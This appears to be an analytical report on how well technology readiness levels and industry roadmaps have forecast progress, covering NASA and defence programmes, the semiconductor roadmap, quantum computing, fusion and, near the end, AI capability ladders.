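An invented example shows how much difference averaging can make. Six programmes start at TRL 4 and overrun by 0, 10, 30, 80, 140 and 208%, and six start at TRL 7 and overrun by 0, 5, 15, 20, 34 and 40%. Their averages are 78% and 19%, as in the NASA data. A curve can pass through both averages exactly, which gives an R² of 1, but the starting level accounts for only 23% of the variation among the twelve programmes. The other 77% is variation among programmes that started at the same level, which averaging removes.

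El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, report that the risk-management specialist Edmund Conrow repeated the calculations behind the NASA result, adjusted R² for the small amount of data, and got 0.52 and 0.02. They don't explain how the two calculations differed. For a curve through five averages, the adjustment alone would lower R² only from 0.94 to 0.92, so Conrow must have changed something else, most likely by using the individual programmes. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, later analysed schedule changes separately, using data from the same NASA cost researchers, and got an R² of 0.26, which would mean that TRL accounts for about a quarter of the differences between programmes.

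Dubos and colleagues advised caution about the 0.94, though they still called their model accurate. Two of them, Dubos and Saleh, later wrote in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio* that technology maturity alone can't explain how much schedules slip or why the slippage varies. They added the number of instruments as a factor, because a spacecraft cannot launch until its last instrument is ready. If each instrument independently had a 90% chance of being ready on time, a spacecraft with two instruments would have an 81% chance of having them all ready on time, and one with ten would have a 35% chance, even if both spacecraft had the same average TRL.

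### How long the later stages took

Slippage measures the error in a plan. A manager may also want to know how many years a technology needs to get from its current TRL to TRL 9. El-Khoury and Kenley studied this using data on 19 aeronautical technologies from a 1999 NASA study, in which staff told interviewers how long each step took.

The time remaining varied widely. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far cases typically lie from the average, was more than ten years up to TRL 5 and fell to 5.6 years at TRL 6. El-Khoury and Kenley say this sharp fall supports advice from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO recommends that a technology reach TRL 7 before engineers develop a product around it.

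One technology accounts for the sharp fall. The tiltrotor, which lets an aircraft take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane, took 22 years to get from TRL 5 to TRL 6. The other eleven technologies that reached TRL 9 each took less than two years over that step. Without the tiltrotor, the standard deviation calculated from El-Khoury and Kenley's published durations is about 5.3 years at TRL 3, 4.6 years at TRL 5 and 4.4 years at TRL 6. A forecaster shouldn't ignore the tiltrotor, because managers need to know about a 22-year delay, but one technology is weak evidence that the risk drops at TRL 6.

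Even after a technology had reached TRL 6, it was hard to predict when it would finish. The twelve with complete histories took between 1.3 and 19 years to get from TRL 6 to TRL 9, with a median of about five years. The quickest was a system for managing traffic on the ground at airports, and the slowest was again the tiltrotor.

A technology's own history might be a better guide than its level, but mainly in the early steps. El-Khoury and Kenley found that a technology that moved quickly through one early step usually moved quickly through the next. The time from TRL 2 to 3 had a correlation of 0.91 with the time from TRL 3 to 4, where 1 would be a perfect match. Early times had little relation to times after TRL 6. The time from TRL 3 to 4 had a correlation of only 0.11 with the time from TRL 6 to 7, and of −0.26 with the time from TRL 7 to 8. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because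 the work passes from laboratory researchers to engineers who have to build an operational system.

The only strong correlation between an early and a late step is negative, at −0.61. Technologies that moved quickly from TRL 1 to 2 tended to move slowly from TRL 8 to 9. With 28 pairs of steps to compare and only twelve complete histories, this may well be due to chance.

El-Khoury then tried ten ways of using a technology's past steps to forecast its later ones. The best of them cut the median forecast error by about 15%, compared with predicting the median time for each step. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the best of ten methods on a small sample is likely to have done well partly by luck. El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge this possibility and suggest using the median until someone has tested the method on more data.

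The interviewers smoothed dates in the records that staff couldn't remember. One graphite-fibre engine part appears to have spent exactly 1.9 years on each of its eight steps, which looks like a total of about 15 years divided by eight. This smoothing makes the steps of one technology look more similar in length than they were, so it may have inflated the early correlations.

### The technologies missing from the data

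All 19 technologies reached at least TRL 6, so the sample excludes any that failed earlier. This is survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose ten technologies are at TRL 3. Four reach TRL 9 after six years, two reach it after twelve, and the agency cancels the other four after eight. The six that reached TRL 9 took eight years on average. A manager who relied on that average would ignore a 40% chance that the technology never arrives. If the four cancelled technologies would have needed 20 years each, the average for all ten would have been 12.8 years.

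El-Khoury and Kenley see one advantage in the omission, because it removes budget cuts and changed requirements from the data. The sample is therefore suitable for estimating how long a technology takes if it succeeds, but it can't be used to estimate how likely success is. A funder choosing among technologies at TRL 3 needs to know both. The 28 NASA programmes have a similar limit, because only a completed programme has a final duration to compare with the plan.

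A larger sample doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (2022), Metcalf, Schendt and Vera collected TRL histories for about 400 components in programmes to modernise American warheads. They calculated the mean and spread of the time components took to move from each TRL to the next, added these times together and simulated when a whole weapon would be ready. A warhead can't go into production until all its components have reached TRL 8, so the slowest 5 to 20% of components determine the date. The researchers admit that their forecasts are probably too short, since the components that had reached TRL 7 or 8 by the time of the study were likely to be the easy ones.

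Their method of adding up the spread also assumes that the steps are independent. If two steps each have a standard deviation of two years, their total has a standard deviation of 2.8 years when the steps are independent, but 3.9 years when their correlation is 0.9, as it was for some early steps at NASA. The warhead forecasts may therefore be too narrow as well as too short.

The same records show that components don't always move through the TRLs in order. Some skipped a level or reached two at once, usually because of how staff dated the paperwork. Others moved down when a technology didn't work as expected or an older part turned out not to meet the new requirements. Metcalf and colleagues corrected the paperwork errors and filled in missing levels, but kept the real reversals, which they treated as a source of risk.

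El-Khoury and Kenley had an even larger set, covering 582 Army technologies from 2005 to 2009, but its dates were planned rather than actual. They read the dates from low-resolution charts, with errors of up to half a year, and most technologies had data for only one or two steps. To test whether the levels divide development into distinct stages, they compared the time for a single step, such as TRL 1 to 2, with the time for a longer stretch that included it, such as TRL 1 to 3. All eight comparisons showed a clear difference, even after El-Khoury added random variation to imitate real overruns. But a single step always takes less time than the stretch that includes it, so the test was almost certain to find a difference. The result shows that Army planners allowed some time for each step, but not how long the steps took.

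Some evidence suggests that the NASA durations also apply elsewhere. In *It's All Rocket Science*, Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012) compared them with Department of Energy projects for stabilising nuclear materials and concluded that the two fields develop technology at very similar speeds. The department had used a different maturity scale, so the researchers tried 33 ways of converting its scores into TRLs and judged each partly by how closely the resulting times matched NASA's. Choosing a conversion this way is bound to make the two fields look alike. The comparison also covered only the steps between TRL 5 and TRL 7.

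### What a TRL leaves out

A TRL shows which tests a technology has passed, but not how hard the remaining ones will be. A technology at TRL 6 may still need years of expensive work, while one at TRL 2 may be quick and easy to finish. Risk does tend to fall as the TRL rises, but El-Khoury and Kenley point out that this is because fewer steps remain that could go wrong.

An engineering manager at BP told Olechowski and colleagues about a blowout preventer, a safety device that seals an oil well in an emergency. It needed new valves that nobody had tested under the sea, so the valves were at TRL 3. BP rated the whole device by its least mature part, so it was at TRL 3 too, which alarmed senior managers. But engineers could test the valves in a pressure chamber and quickly bring them to TRL 5. The low level correctly showed that a test was missing, but the managers took it to mean that the test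 would be hard to pass.

Two other scales rate the difficulty of the remaining work, which TRLs leave out. John Mankins, who wrote NASA's description of the nine TRLs, proposed the research and development degree of difficulty, or R&D3, in 1998. Its five levels range from work almost certain to succeed to work that depends on a fundamental breakthrough. In 2007, James Bilbro introduced the advancement degree of difficulty, or AD2, which rates the risk of the remaining development on nine levels. An engineer would give the BP valves a low TRL and a low difficulty score, but might give a fusion reactor a far higher difficulty score despite higher TRLs for some of its parts.

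These scales rate the right thing, the difficulty of the remaining work, but the rating is a forecast. An assessor can support a TRL with test reports, while a difficulty score depends on someone's judgement of work that hasn't happened yet. The score is only as reliable as the assessor's past forecasts, and few organisations seem to keep a record of those. NASA staff told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency had no standard way of measuring the effort needed to progress. On one project, BP used a method similar to R&D3, classing more than 500 components by TRL and by low, medium or high difficulty. At Alstom, which makes power equipment, one team used the TRL as one of several inputs to estimate a technology's chance of success.

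Assigning a TRL involves judgement, even though the level is a record of past tests. A manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology always gives it a higher TRL than everyone else. At Bombardier, reviewers who had read the same definition disagreed about whether a level required a physical test or only a simulation. A plan that starts from an inflated TRL will allow too little time, even if the average time for each step is correct.

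People sometimes assign readiness levels according to the schedule, so those levels can't provide independent evidence about it. The nuclear weapons programme also uses manufacturing readiness levels, which rate how ready a component is for production. Metcalf and colleagues found that these levels didn't help predict the timetable. Components with high scores kept having production problems, and factory staff explained that they often raised the score when the programme reached a milestone, whether or not they could make the part.

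### Averages of levels

Many forecasting models average the TRLs of a system's components, as the NASA study did. Conrow objects that TRLs are ordinal, so the letters A to I would contain the same information, and nobody would try to average C and I.

Averaging technology readiness levels (TRLs) can change which of two systems looks more mature. A satellite with half its cost in a component at TRL 3 and half in one at TRL 9 has a cost-weighted average of 6, the same as a satellite with both components at TRL 6. Before the first satellite can fly, engineers must take one component through six more levels, while the second needs two components to advance three levels each. Whether these are equal amounts of work depends on the sizes of the steps, which the TRL scale doesn't give.

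Conrow tried to supply the sizes by asking experts to compare the maturity of every pair of levels. His result was:

adjusted TRL = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

On this scale, the satellite with one component at TRL 3 and one at TRL 9 averages 4.9, while the satellite with both at TRL 6 averages 2.9. The two averages were equal before the adjustment, so whether the satellites look equally mature depends on the scale the analyst chooses. El-Khoury and Kenley also doubt that the experts' answers are very meaningful, because it is unclear what "2.5 times as mature" would mean. They would prefer to calibrate the levels against something measurable, such as the risk of a cost overrun.

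In *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) measured the steps between TRLs by development cost. They used the costs of recent NASA missions, and of several instruments on the Mars Science Laboratory, at formal reviews that correspond roughly to particular TRLs. The steps were unequal, and the largest lay between TRL 6 and TRL 8. After that the cost of progress levelled off, giving an S-shaped curve. Conrow's formula, by contrast, makes the step from TRL 8 to TRL 9 the largest. The two calibrations measure different things, so both may be right, but a forecaster would get different answers from them. Jackson and colleagues add that the sizes of the steps can vary from one technology to another, in which case no single calibration will fit every technology.

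Adding a difficulty score doesn't avoid the problem. In 2002 Mankins proposed an index that multiplies the number of levels a technology has left by its R&D3 difficulty score and by a measure of how much the system needs it, then averages the results over all the technologies in the system. The index counts a move from TRL 2 to TRL 4 the same as one from TRL 6 to TRL 8, although Jackson and colleagues found that the second usually costs much more.

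El-Khoury and Kenley suggest treating each TRL as a separate category and estimating the differences between them from the data. The observed averages in the NASA table come close to this, because they don't assume any particular distance between TRL 4 and TRL 5. But the researchers had already used cost-weighted averages to assign programmes to levels, so a programme listed at TRL 6 may have had hardly any components at that level.

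### Weapon programmes and recent evidence

Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 Department of Defense programmes that shows the same pattern as the NASA results, in a larger sample and without fitting a curve. Programmes that had reached at least TRL 7 when system development began finished almost on time and on budget. The others were 20 months late on average, and their development costs grew by 32%.

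The difference doesn't prove that immature technology caused the delays. An ambitious weapon is likely to need new technology and also to be complicated, and either could make it late. This hardly matters for a forecast, since a low TRL can help predict delay whatever the cause. It matters more for a manager considering waiting until the technology matures. Waiting should reduce slippage, because the programme then starts with less left to invent. But a forecast of when the weapon will be ready must also include the years spent reaching TRL 7, even if the programme then finishes on schedule.

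Kamp and Malalla (2019), in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, studied 48 weapon programmes between 2007 and 2017. Public documents rarely give technology readiness levels (TRLs), so they estimated each programme's TRL from the tests it had completed, which produced 151 observations from different years. They found a statistically significant link between a programme's TRL and the change in its schedule. Their model predicted the TRL from the schedule and test results, and was exactly right in 56.3% of cases and within one level in 84.8%.

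For comparison, someone who always guessed TRL 8, the most common level in the data, would have been exactly right in 36% of cases and within one level in 70%. The model did better than that, but it never predicted TRL 5 or TRL 7. It also estimates readiness from schedule performance, which is the reverse of a forecast. Kamp and Malalla conclude that a programme's failure to keep to its schedule is a sign of immaturity, which is useful for auditing a programme but comes too late for planning it. They excluded cancelled programmes, so survivorship bias affects these results too.

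GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives the latest figures on American weapons. Since 2018 the Department of Defense has had a fast route for prototypes and urgent equipment, which programmes are meant to complete within five years. Of 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies at the start. GAO reports that seven of eight current programmes still do, and that nine programmes that began with several immature technologies had made limited progress. Across the department's major programmes, the average time to deliver a first capability has risen to more than 12 years.

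These findings suggest that a five-year limit doesn't make technology mature in five years. They are weaker evidence about how well TRLs predict delay, because testing that would require a comparison with the 22 programmes that started with mature technology. GAO also blames the 12-year average partly on overly prescriptive requirements, which can delay a weapon at any TRL.

NASA's recent record looks better. GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024) found that nine of the eleven projects that reported critical technologies had brought them to TRL 6 by their preliminary design review. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) found that only two of 18 projects in development had reported delays in the previous year, totaling two months. This is consistent with mature technology keeping projects on schedule, but the 18 projects were already building and testing their designs,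 and one year is a short period in which to fall behind. The portfolio's cumulative delays still totaled 14 years.

Civilian funders have begun to use TRLs to forecast whether a project will reach a given level before its funding ends. ERA-LEARN's *EC Report on Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) to analyse Technology Progression* describes a European Commission study of Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. Most projects start between TRL 1 and TRL 3, and almost half reach TRL 6 to 8 by the end. These figures give a funder a starting estimate for a typical project but don't show which projects will succeed.

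The consultancy Technopolis Group analysed data from energy innovation programmes and found that a project's chance of reaching TRL 7 or above depended mainly on its starting TRL, the TRL its team expected to reach, and its planned or actual length. The amount of funding made no significant difference once the model included those factors. The team's expectation is already a forecast, so the starting TRL may add less than it seems to if the team also knew how difficult the remaining work would be.

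## Are roadmaps more accurate when their authors also build the technology?

Building the technology makes a roadmap more accurate only when the builders can bring about the next stage by investing together. Most carmakers that forecast when their own automated cars would arrive were wrong. Chipmakers did much better with their dates for shrinking the features on a chip, and reached several generations years early. But their roadmaps also overestimated processor clock speeds almost tenfold, and their dates for a new printing technology and a larger silicon wafer were far too early. IBM delivered its quantum processors on time, but they weren't as useful as it had expected. The organisation building the ITER fusion reactor has moved its main date back by twelve years.

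### How the chip roadmap worked

To make smaller transistors, a chipmaker needs finer lithography (the step that prints patterns with light), new light-sensitive coatings, new etching machines and new measuring instruments. None of these is much use until the others are ready, so a supplier that finishes two years early has no buyers, and one that finishes two years late delays everyone else. To avoid this, the industry agreed on dates by which each should be ready.

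In November 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association held a three-day workshop in Texas for about 200 people from companies, universities and government. According to Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps*, the participants started from a table that extended the historical trend in feature sizes to 2007. Eleven working groups then set out what their fields, such as lithography or packaging, would have to deliver for each generation. The result was the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and it became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The engineering association IEEE has continued it since 2016 as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS).

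The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) involved 1,288 experts, just over half from chipmakers and a fifth from suppliers of equipment and materials. They set values for every year to 2020 and coloured them by readiness, with red for those that nobody yet knew how to manufacture. A date counted as met when one company had started production and a second had followed within three months. Suppliers had to deliver trial versions of their tools two to three years before production, which meant 2007 or 2008 for a production date of 2010.

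The contributors partly agreed with some people who saw the roadmap as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies used its dates to compare themselves with each other, and researchers worked on the problems it identified.

### How accurate were the dates for smaller features?

The roadmap's main measure was the half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring metal lines on a chip. The table compares the 1994 roadmap with the dates in later editions.

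| Feature size | Forecast in 1994 | First production | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1998 | On time |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 or 2000 | 1 or 2 years early |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 or 2002 | 2 or 3 years early |
| 100 nm | 2007 | By 2004 | At least 3 years early |
| 70 nm | 2010 | By 2007 | At least 3 years early |

The arrival dates are slightly uncertain. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, a 2000 update, gives 1999 for 180 nm and forecasts 2001 for 130 nm. Industry surveys in the 2005 ITRS imply 2000 and 2002 instead.

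Most of these generations arrived early, so the roadmap did not simply fulfill itself. The planners had assumed three years per generation. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts doubted the industry could keep up even that pace, but the planners couldn't agree on how to model a slowdown. Instead, chipmakers sped up in the late 1990s because their chips were growing too large and smaller features would limit that. Competition probably also contributed, since a company that only met the published date would reach the market at the same time as its rivals.

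It is hard to say how much the roadmap contributed. Chipmakers had kept to the three-year pace since the mid-1970s, long before anyone wrote a roadmap, so a forecaster could have produced the 1994 dates by extending the trend. Better evidence comes from the early 2000s, when the trend was in danger. Transistors had become so small that current leaked through them, and engineers had to redesign them. Intel's Gargini wrote in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* that most of the red areas, where nobody had a solution, were within five years' reach.

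IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) credits the 1998 roadmap with setting out strained silicon, new gate materials and a fin-shaped transistor, which entered production in 2003, 2007 and 2011 respectively. According to IEEE's *2023 IRDS Chairman's Editorial* (2023), the international roadmap made it possible to mobilise the resources for this work. The editorial adds that researchers had proposed strained silicon and the fin-shaped transistor long before, and that the Belgian research centre IMEC showed that the solutions were feasible after the American consortium Sematech declined to make prototypes. Both accounts come from the roadmap's organisers, who have an interest in its reputation. Still, the roadmap seems to have been good at identifying what the industry would need, even when its dates were wrong. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*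 (2011) records that a company first announced production of multi-gate transistors, which include the fin-shaped design, four years before the roadmap's date of 2015.

Later chip generations arrived late. The 2005 ITRS forecast that processors would reach an 18 nm half-pitch in 2018, but IEEE reports that chips with this spacing arrived in 2020. The two-year delay on a 13-year forecast is a schedule slippage of 15%. The 2011 ITRS forecast that processors would pass 18 nm by 2017, so it was off by three years on a six-year forecast, a slippage of 50%. The newer forecast was worse because it assumed a new processor generation every two years until 2013.

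### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it can take each second. In 2005 the ITRS contributors calculated future clock speeds from the speed of a single transistor. They assumed that a transistor's switching delay would fall by 14.7% a year and that a clock cycle would last as long as twelve logic-gate delays. Clock speed would therefore grow by about 17% a year (1 / (1 − 0.147) = 1.172), reaching 23 GHz in 2013 and 73 GHz in 2020. The 2001 edition was similarly optimistic, with a forecast of 28.8 GHz for 2016, according to slides by Kahng (2002).

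The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) cut the growth rate to about 8% a year, starting from 4.7 GHz. Over ten years the two rates give very different results:

4.7 × 1.17¹⁰ ≈ 23 GHz

4.7 × 1.08¹⁰ ≈ 10 GHz

The actual revision was even larger, because the 2005 edition had projected 9.3 GHz by 2007. The 2007 edition roughly halved both the starting frequency and the growth rate. In 2011 the contributors cut both again, to 3.6 GHz in 2010 and 4% annual growth.

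| Edition | Growth per year | Clock speed forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 17% | 45.5 GHz |
| 2007 | About 8% | 9.9 GHz |
| 2011 | 4% | 4.7 GHz |

Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2017 reached 4.7 GHz in short bursts, and IBM's mainframe processor ran at 5.2 GHz. The 2011 forecast has stayed accurate since then. Intel's fastest desktop processors reached 5.3 GHz in 2020 and 6.0 GHz in 2023, as forecast. But clock speeds had been nearly flat for several years by 2011, so a low growth rate was much easier to predict than in 2005.

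The earlier forecasts failed because of heat. A chip's switching power is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. Engineers had lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, which let them raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. When leakage stopped them from lowering the voltage much further, raising the clock speed made chips hotter. The 2007 forecast assumed that manufacturers could afford to cool at most about 200 watts per chip.

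The builders knew about leakage well before they changed the forecast. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* finds the leakage problems in the 2001 edition and concludes that they were easy to foresee but that solving them took a lot of unpredictable tinkering. The delay may be partly because different groups were responsible for transistors and for whole chips. Even in 2007, the transistor group kept its forecast of 17% while the design group cut its own to 8%.

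Chipmakers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip. Customers wanted faster computing rather than a faster clock, so the missed forecasts mattered less to them than one would expect from the numbers alone.

### Extreme ultraviolet light and larger wafers

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints chip patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm in earlier machines. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, reports that the expected production date slipped from 2009 to 2011 and then to 2013. By 2011 the ITRS expected EUV in 2013 for memory chips and 2015 for processors. According to IEEE, EUV reached high-volume manufacturing in 2019.

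| Year of forecast | Expected production | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2009 | 6 years | 16 years |
| 2005 | 2011 | 6 years | 14 years |
| 2006 | 2013 | 7 years | 13 years |
| 2011 | 2015 (processors) | 4 years | 8 years |

Each time, the wait was roughly two to three times as long as forecast. The companies involved were investing heavily and agreed on what they needed, but they still lacked a powerful enough light source. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the work as a 30-year race, which left the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier.

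While they waited for EUV machines, chipmakers kept shrinking features by printing a single layer in several passes with the older light. This explains how the half-pitch could be only a few years late when the machines were much later. The extra passes were expensive. In a model in the 2011 ITRS, delaying EUV from 2015 to 2017 raised the peak number of masks, the stencils for printing a chip, from 65 to nearly 80.

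The plan for larger wafers failed, and nobody has put 450 mm wafers into volume production. Chipmakers cut chips from round silicon wafers, and a 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of the usual 300 mm wafer. The 2005 ITRS forecast volume production on 450 mm wafers in 2012. STRJ (2008), the Japanese roadmap committee, reported that the 2007 edition would keep that date in its tables but give a range from 2012 to about 2015 in its text. In 2011, after five large companies had announced a $4.4 billion investment, the ITRS forecast 2015 to 2016.

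The obstacle was mainly economic. Chipmakers expected larger wafers to make chips cheaper, but their suppliers would have had to redesign almost every machine in the factory, and each factory would then have needed fewer machines to make the same number of chips. ASML suspended its 450 mm work in 2013, and the wider effort faded over the following years. Companies can coordinate around a shared date when they all expect to profit from meeting it, but the suppliers had good reason to doubt that they would profit.

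### What "5 nm" means

Engineers call each generation of chip technology a node. The ITRS originally named each node after the smallest half-pitch on any product, usually a memory chip. Each node was about 0.7 times the size of the previous one, which halved the area of a feature (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

By 2005 memory chips and processors were shrinking at different rates, and companies were announcing faster progress using their own measures. The ITRS stopped using the term "technology node" that year to avoid adding to the confusion, but chipmakers kept using it. EDACafe (2020), citing the IRDS, reported that some companies named nodes after the size of the transistor's gate alone, and that the number in each new name was later just 70% of the previous one.

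The chips that manufacturers called "5 nm" in 2020 had metal lines 36 nm apart, so their half-pitch was 18 nm. The 2011 ITRS forecasts for processors stop at 6 nm in 2026. Someone scoring them by the chips' name would conclude that the industry was more than six years ahead of the roadmap, when by half-pitch it was three years behind.

The half-pitch misses some progress, because engineers also fitted more transistors into a given area by changing the transistors' shape and layout. A forecaster who wants to measure that progress should count transistors per square millimetre, since node names aren't measurements.

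### Were the missed numbers only targets?

The ITRS contributors had a defence against the charge of bad forecasting, because they had described the roadmap as more a guide to where research should focus than a forecast. They wrote that it would be "a serious mistake" to assume every number would be achieved. Red values were only warnings of where progress might stop.

The 2005 edition explains that 2012 was chosen as the date for 450 mm wafers to make the working groups study the change. This is a good defence of the date, because it was a target rather than a forecast.

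The idea that the numbers were targets meant to encourage research works less well for clock speed. The 2005 edition lists 5.2 GHz for 2005 itself, when Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.8 GHz. Intel had cancelled a 4 GHz version the year before. A target for the current year can't encourage much research, so the contributors most likely continued an old calculation without checking it against the processors on sale. The roadmap also says it "predicts the main trends" of the industry and describes its numbers as best current estimates. Readers who used the clock speeds to plan products would have been misled, whatever the contributors intended.

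If missing a target isn't a forecasting error, meeting one doesn't prove that someone forecast well. The chipmakers' success with smaller features is partly evidence of how hard they worked to achieve it.

### Did more qubits make quantum computers useful?

In a roadmap published in September 2020, IBM promised processors with 127 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023. It unveiled all three in the promised years.

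IBM had expected the largest of these processors, Condor, to be a turning point, when the company could begin to correct errors and look for problems that a quantum computer solves better than the best supercomputers. But when IBM unveiled Condor in December 2023, it put more emphasis on Heron, a new processor with only 133 qubits and much lower error rates.

If each operation in a quantum calculation has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that N operations all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. At an error rate of 0.5%, a calculation of 1,000 operations has less than a 1% chance of running without an error. At 0.1%, the chance is about 37%. Adding qubits with the same error rate doesn't improve either figure.

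In June 2023 IBM researchers used a 127-qubit processor to simulate a magnetic material and presented the result as evidence that such machines could be useful before they could correct errors. Within weeks, other researchers matched the results on ordinary computers. By November 2025 IBM had reached 1,121 qubits but was still waiting for the first confirmed case of quantum advantage, where a quantum computer outperforms any ordinary method. It expected one by the end of 2026.

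IBM has since changed how it measures progress. In its 2022 roadmap, it promised a system called Kookaburra with more than 4,000 qubits in 2025. It dropped that goal before the deadline and reused the name for a different processor, planned for 2026, that would test parts of an error-corrected computer. Someone who checks only the name could wrongly conclude that the original system was just a year late.

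IBM states its newer goals in logical qubits, each of which spreads its information over many physical qubits so that the machine can detect and correct errors. In its June 2025 roadmap, IBM promised a computer called Starling in 2029, with 200 logical qubits that can perform 100 million operations. Counting operations as well as qubits is a better measure because it includes how long a calculation the machine can run. IBM has shown that it can deliver physical qubits on time, but that record is harder to use as evidence here because Starling depends on error correction at a scale that nobody had demonstrated when IBM set the date.

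Google based its roadmap on error correction from the start. The last of its six milestones is a large error-corrected computer, which the company said in 2021 it aimed to build by 2029. The first was a calculation that ordinary computers could not do. Google announced this result in 2019, but other researchers later found much faster ways to do the calculation on ordinary machines. The second milestone, in 2023, was to show that a logical qubit makes fewer errors when it uses more physical qubits.

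The third milestone is a logical qubit that makes about one error per million cycles of error correction. In December 2024 Google reported about 1.4 errors per thousand cycles using 101 physical qubits, and estimated that reaching the milestone would take about 1,457 physical qubits if the trend continued. It was still working towards the milestone at the end of 2025. Google has reached its milestones in order so far, but it set dates for few of them, so little of its timing can be checked before 2029.

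In 2026, it is too early to tell whether either 2029 date will be met. IBM and Google set their own goals and announce when they have met them, as AI companies do with their dated goals. Chipmakers did the same, but sales were also a check on their progress. A smaller transistor was usually cheaper and faster, so customers bought chips that met the target. Condor's qubit count gave customers little reason to buy it.

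### Fusion and the cost of a date

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for fusion power, which would produce electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. The plan covered five possible budgets. A demonstration power plant would run in 1990 with the largest budget, in 1998 with the middle one, and in 2005 with the second smallest. With the smallest, the planners expected that a practical plant might never be built.

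Congress passed a law in 1980 that aimed for a demonstration plant around the end of the century but didn't provide the money. By the 1990s, US spending on fusion, adjusted for inflation, was well below the smallest of the five budgets. No demonstration plant exists, as the planners had predicted for that level of funding.

The 1990 and 1998 dates can't be counted as either failed or correct forecasts, because the government never met the conditions. Some of the physics was still unknown in 1976. In the early 1980s, researchers found that heating the fuel more strongly made it lose energy faster. More money might have solved such problems sooner, but we can't tell from the plan how much sooner. A chipmaker that agreed to a roadmap date could decide to fund the work itself, while the fusion planners depended on Congress for money.

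ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France whose builders have most of the money. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building it, and each makes some of its parts.

| Year of schedule | Start of operation | Start of deuterium-tritium fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | — |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

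The last column matters more, because ITER needs deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, to produce large amounts of fusion power. In 2010, that stage was forecast to be 17 years away. It has slipped by 12 years so far, or 71% of the original wait. The dates in the middle column aren't fully comparable, because until 2024 they referred to a brief first test of an incomplete machine, whereas the new plan starts with a more complete one that can do research straight away. Part of the nine-year delay in that column therefore comes from reordering the work. The rest has several causes, including the pandemic and repairs to defective large components.

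Chipmakers had two advantages over ITER besides money. They started a new generation every two or three years and could learn from the last one, while ITER's engineers are building their machine for the first time. The ITRS also needed only two companies to meet its dates. If ten chipmakers each had an independent 30% chance of being ready by a given date, there would be an 85% chance that at least two were ready. A reactor can't start until every essential part is ready, just as a spacecraft with many instruments can't launch until the last essential one is ready.

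## Have AI capability ladders predicted AI progress?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind put no dates in their ladders for AI, so the ladders predicted at most the order in which capabilities would arrive. People who did attach dates to stages have mostly been too cautious about AI's test scores and its results in mathematics, and too hopeful about how soon it would take over whole jobs. OpenAI's stages have arrived in roughly numerical order, but only if a stage counts as reached when its first convincing example appears. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, but OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most research tasks of four to eight hours without human help.

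### Two ladders without dates

Both ladders describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Google DeepMind's ladder came first. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argued that the SAE levels had given engineers and lawmakers a common language for automated driving, and that AGI needed one too. It kept the numbering from 0 to 5, but its levels compare an AI system's performance with that of people, whereas the SAE levels describe how a car and its driver divide the work.

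| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Not applicable |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3 | Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | Better than about 99% of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The scale's other axis is generality, which is whether a system performs at a given level in one task or across a wide range of them. Morris and colleagues rated the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as general but only emerging. They thought no general system had yet reached Level 2, which would require matching the median skilled adult in most intellectual tasks. The SAE levels, by contrast, use one number for both how much a system does and where it can do it.

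OpenAI's ladder has only one axis. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made it public in July 2024. The definitions in this table come from an internal document that Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) summarised.

| Level | Name | What the AI can do | Possible first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
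| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions | OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 |
| 4 | Innovators | Aid in invention | Mathematical discoveries, 2026 |
| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of an organisation | None so far |

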